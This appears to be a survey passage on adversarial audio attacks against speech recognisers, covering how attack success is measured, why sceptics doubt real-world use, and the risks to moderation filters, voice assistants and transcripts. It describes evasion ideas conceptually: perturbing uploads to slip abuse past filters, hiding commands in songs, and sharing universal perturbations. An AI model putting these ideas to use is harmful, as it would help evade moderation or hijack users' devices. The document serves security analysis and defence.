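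An attack's success rate depends on how the sound reaches the recogniser. Qin and colleagues' masking attack on Lingvo worked every time with files and never in simulated rooms. The rate also depends on the target phrase. They gave each recording a target of about the same length as the original, because they considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a 20-word sentence. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether a long command can be hidden in a short clip. Computing time also affects the rate. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if their search had found nothing after 500 rounds, so a longer search might have raised their 87% success rate.

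### Ways to count a success

Many studies of targeted attacks count an attack as successful only if the recogniser outputs the exact target sentence. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021), for example, the success rate is the share of test recordings for which the recogniser outputs the target and nothing else. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) uses this criterion and a looser one, which allows a word error rate of up to 50% against the target. With a four-word target, a transcript with two wrong words would pass the looser test.

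Other studies give partial credit. *GhostWord* (2026), which studies recognisers whose training data an attacker has corrupted, measures the fraction of target words that appear in the transcript. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) reports the WER against the target, as Schönherr and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the target was among the recogniser's top few transcripts.

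Studies of untargeted attacks usually report the rise in WER, either in percentage points or relative to the clean WER. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) reports increases of 980% for DeepSpeech and 368% for Kaldi. If these are relative, a clean WER of 5% would rise to 54% for DeepSpeech and 23% for Kaldi. Relative figures make accurate recognisers look worse. For example, adding 32 percentage points is a 1,600% increase if the clean WER is 2%, but a 320% increase if it is 10%.

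One result can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose somebody says "play the next song please" and the attacker wants the model to transcribe it as "open the front door". The table shows how five invented results would score.

| Transcript | Exact target? | Target words present | WER against target | WER against speech | Target in top five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open the front door" | Yes | 100% | 0% | 80% | Yes |
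| "open the front door please" | No | 100% | 25% | 60% | No |
| "play the front door" | No | 75% | 25% | 60% | No |
| (empty) | No | 0% | 100% | 100% | No |
| "play the next song please" | No | 25% | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The transcripts "open the front door please" and "play the front door" have the same WER as each other, whether measured against the target or the speech, but only the first is likely to unlock a door. The empty transcript would suit an attacker who wants to evade a filter, though not one trying to plant a command. In the last row, the recogniser transcribes the speech correctly, but the attack still counts as a success under the top-five rule because the target appears further down the list.

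Studies also differ in what they count. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) counts an attack on a command as successful if at least one altered recording produces an exact match. Devil's Whisper used a similar rule, so its result of 39 working commands out of 40 does not show how often a single play succeeded. Suppose each altered recording has an independent 20% chance of working and the attacker makes ten for each command. An attacker who can find out beforehand which recordings work would succeed on about 89% of commands (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who has a single try would succeed on 20%.

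No single number measures everything an attacker needs. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) reports four measures: the word error rate (WER), the similarity to the original audio, the share of attacks that work on a given recogniser, and how well a detector spots the attacks.

### From a success rate to the chance of a successful attack

An attack on a real system has to pass several stages, and most published rates cover only one. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose noise computed on a public model transfers to the victim's recogniser 30% of the time, the loudspeaker and the room preserve 40% of those successes, and half of what remains goes unnoticed. The chance that one try works is

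0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06,

or 6%. If twenty tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71,

or about 71%.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages is valid only if each rate was measured on attempts that passed the previous stage. Rates from separate studies rarely meet this condition. For example, louder noise tends to work better when played aloud in a room, but people notice it more often, so it would be wrong to combine a playback success rate for loud noise with a listening test on quiet noise.

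Real tries are not independent either. Whether noise transfers depends largely on how similar the two models are, which doesn't change between tries. Suppose the 30% means that the noise always transfers to three in ten recognisers and never to the others. One try against a randomly chosen recogniser still works 6% of the time. Each try against a vulnerable recogniser has a 20% chance, so twenty tries almost always include a success, and the overall chance across all recognisers is about 30%. If somebody notices half the tries, and the first person to notice ends the attack, the overall chance falls to about 9%.

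Dependence can also help the attacker. Somebody who owns the same product can test hundreds of recordings at home, where nobody else hears the failures, and keep one that fools it. A single try against the victim then only has to work in the victim's room and go unnoticed by the victim, so it succeeds 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the time.

### Why sceptics expect attackers to do something easier

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classified real attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attacker must start with someone else's input and change it so slightly that nobody could tell. Others may change it noticeably if they preserve its content, or build their own input as long as it looks unsuspicious or carries a certain message. The freest attacker can submit anything.

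By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes indistinguishable from the original, but had found no compelling example. A faint change may help an attacker deny responsibility or avoid discovery for longer, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a bigger change. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

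They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that increases errors on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. To show that robustness within a noise limit may offer little protection against other changes, they tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its limit. Changing only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing randomly oriented lines across the digits caused an error after a median of six queries, without access to the model's weights.

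Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on other models. By that standard, adversarial noise is more worrying than a rare natural error, because an attacker can use a gradient to find it directly.

The sceptics also have evidence about how attackers behave. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics. The researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. They identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, according to a summary by NIST (2025), the American standards institute. Their conference slides give about 9,000 uncertain pages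 instead. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had computed anything from the model.

Real-world risk also depends on how much time and money an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first, so query counts don't measure the attacker's time. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of algorithms. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the researchers reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. A real product also has more parts than its model. A spammer on Facebook, for instance, has to get past several layers of filtering, some of which don't use machine learning.

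Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the costs into a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by defending it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacked inputs cause no more errors than clean ones in the defended model, and that all errors are equally costly. The defence then breaks even when

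p · A = z.

If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the defence may cost at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. But an attacker's errors may do more harm than ordinary ones. If they cost k times as much, the condition becomes

k · p · (A − z) = (1 − p) · z.

At 95% accuracy, a defence that lowers accuracy by five points is worth using once about 5% of inputs are attacks if k = 1, or about one in 1,800 if k = 100. The formula therefore supports the sceptics' view only where attacks are rare and their consequences are ordinary.

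### Why the attacks could still matter

The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from phishing, spam and other fields in which the defender keeps the model secret. Speech recognition is different because many good recognisers are open. Raff and colleagues make an exception for cases in which thieves have already stolen data about the model, or the company has to give users a copy that they can take apart. They consider robust models most useful in these cases. Open recognisers resemble the second case because anyone can get a copy and examine it.

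An attacker who has the model's weights can spend as long as they like perturbing an audio file. *Decoding Deception* (2025) reports perturbations at 35 dB that take less than a minute to compute. Failed attempts use only computing time, because the attacker can run the recogniser privately and submit the file only once the noise works. During this testing, the operator has no queries to count or account to block. Many attackers also don't need the model to output a particular sentence. A wrong transcript is enough to get past a filter, and causing one takes less noise than making the model transcribe a chosen command.

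One person can compute a universal perturbation, such as the sound that silences Whisper, and share it as an ordinary audio file that others can use without knowing how to make it. This weakens the argument that real attackers lack the expertise, though the practical difficulties remain. A security practitioner quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' conference poster said that the hard part of such an attack is building a tool whose attacks vary and carry no recognisable mark, rather than the optimisation. A widely shared sound would be easy to recognise, and an operator could block it.

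Attackers may also change their methods. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Moderation of uploaded audio

Olivier and Raj describe how an uploader could perturb a hateful recording so that it gets past a platform's filter, which transcribes uploads and searches the text for abuse. The uploader chooses the recording, delivers it as a file, has plenty of time and doesn't care what the false transcript says. If the platform uses an unmodified open recogniser, the uploader also has white-box access. These are close to the conditions in which researchers measured the highest error rates.

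A high WER does not guarantee evasion, however. Whisper large got about 34% of words wrong at 40 dB. If a recording contains three banned words, and each has an independent 34% chance of being transcribed wrong, all three disappear from the transcript only 4% of the time. An attacker could do better by aiming the noise at those three words and checking the result before uploading, but the WER alone does not show how much better.

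The sceptics' strongest point here is that the noise need not be faint. The audience wants to hear the message and may accept loud music, a distorted voice or a code word, just as it accepts a cropped boxing match. The platform can also rely on user reports and on moderators who listen to the recording. Faint noise still attracts less attention than cruder tricks, because the recording sounds normal. Of the three uses considered here, the laboratory results are most relevant to this one, but even if the recogniser resisted faint noise, people could evade the filter in other ways.

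Olivier and Raj also mention the opposite attack, which makes a harmless recording look hateful so that the platform removes it. The attacker needs a targeted perturbation and has to get the victim to upload the altered file. A moderator who listened would hear nothing wrong and could restore the recording, so the attack is mainly a danger on platforms that remove recordings automatically and make appeals difficult.

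### Voice commands at home

Karla Markert, of the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes a person who hears "good morning" while the recogniser transcribes "delete all data". She warns that attackers could use this method to take control of everything connected to a voice assistant. They would have to make the recogniser output a specific command, usually by playing audio through a loudspeaker and without knowing the model's internals. Tests on devices have shown that this is possible in favourable conditions, but most listeners could hear the added noise.

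Plain speech is a much easier alternative to adversarial audio. An assistant that accepts commands from any voice will also accept them from a visitor, a recording or a television. In June 2014, an actor's command in a Microsoft commercial set off Xbox consoles in viewers' homes. In January 2017, a television presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and the broadcast reportedly triggered orders on viewers' devices. Neither case involved adversarial noise, and perfect speech recognition would not have prevented either one.

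Gilmer and colleagues point out that disguising the command helps an attacker only in a fairly narrow situation. Someone else must be in the room, since otherwise the attacker could simply speak the command. The assistant must also carry it out without an audible reply, which would alert that person. Even then, an unintelligible noise might arouse no more suspicion than a slightly altered song. They note that a device could counter the attack by notifying its owner whenever it receives a command, which needs no change to the recogniser.

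Hidden commands are more concerning when one recording reaches many homes. To use invented numbers again, if a song with a hidden command played near 100,000 assistants and worked on 1% of them, 1,000 would carry out the command. That rate would be too low for a burglar targeting one home, but it could be enough for somebody who wanted to cause widespread nuisance or sell something. However, 100,000 households would also have a chance to notice, and the manufacturer could block the command for everyone after the first complaints. For a single home, recognising authorised speakers or confirming important commands would probably matter more than resistance to faint noise.

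### Captions and records that people rely on

Captions, meeting minutes and medical notes are vulnerable in a different way because their readers often never hear the recording. An attacker might want a transcript to omit a promise or reverse a statement. None of the usual success measures captures this kind of attack well, since a missing "not" hardly changes the WER of a long transcript.

The attacker needs access to the sound before the recogniser transcribes it. Somebody who can alter the stored file may also be able to alter the transcript directly, which is easier. A more plausible attacker is a person who supplies the recording but does not control the transcription, such as one side in a dispute. That person would want the audio to sound authentic if anyone checked it, so a faint perturbation would help, perhaps more than in any of the examples that Gilmer and colleagues considered.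 But anyone who listened would still hear the original words and could tell that the transcript was false. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about altered cheques, where the bank reverses the payment once a clerk looks at the image.

Live captions are harder to attack because the noise has to work on words that nobody has spoken yet. Olivier and Raj warn that altered recordings could also corrupt transcripts that somebody makes with Whisper to train other models. People might never check those transcripts against the audio.

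Ordinary errors are a much more common problem than attacks for most of these records. An hour's meeting at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so at Cohere Transcribe's WER of 8.15% on meetings, the transcript would contain over 700 errors without any attacker. Keeping the audio and checking important passages protects against both kinds of error.

### Has anybody used such an attack?

Published reviews of incident records contain no confirmed case of a malicious attack on a speech recogniser with small adversarial noise. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI systems, and by February 2023 had found no incident caused by adversarial examples of any kind. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In the only case that involved audio, researchers played a universal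 perturbation while somebody spoke, which made a speaker verification system accept the wrong person. Raff and colleagues classed this case as academic work and noted that the attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance between loudspeaker and microphone.

NIST's March 2025 survey of attacks on machine learning describes real-world evasion of face recognition, phishing detectors and malware detectors, but mentions speech only as a subject of research. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. One man passed the checks wearing wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A MITRE fact sheet cites a loss of over $77 million through "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". According to Raff and colleagues, the thieves in that case used stolen photographs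 and deepfakes. Criminals do attack machine learning when there is enough money in it, but these criminals impersonated people and did not use small perturbations.

Evidence from other fields has changed little since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers could instead find adversarial inputs by trial and error. Attackers who don't use gradients may therefore still use adversarial inputs.

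The absence of reports is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. The recording sounds normal, and the false transcript looks like an ordinary recognition error. An investigator would need the exact audio file and a reason to examine it. Companies may also prefer not to publish what they find. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted members share anonymised incident data, so insiders may know of cases that are missing from public lists. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot prove whether real attackers compute gradients, and call for better forensic methods.

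How much we can infer from the lack of reported attacks depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If N attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance q of becoming public, the chance that none has is (1 − q)ᴺ. For 100 attacks, that chance is about 0.003% if q is 10%, but 37% if q is 1%. Nobody knows q for speech, but it surely differs between uses. A household will complain if it receives a dollhouse it never ordered, while a platform may never find out that its filter missed an abusive recording. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence that attacks on home assistants are rare than that nobody has used adversarial noise to evade moderation.
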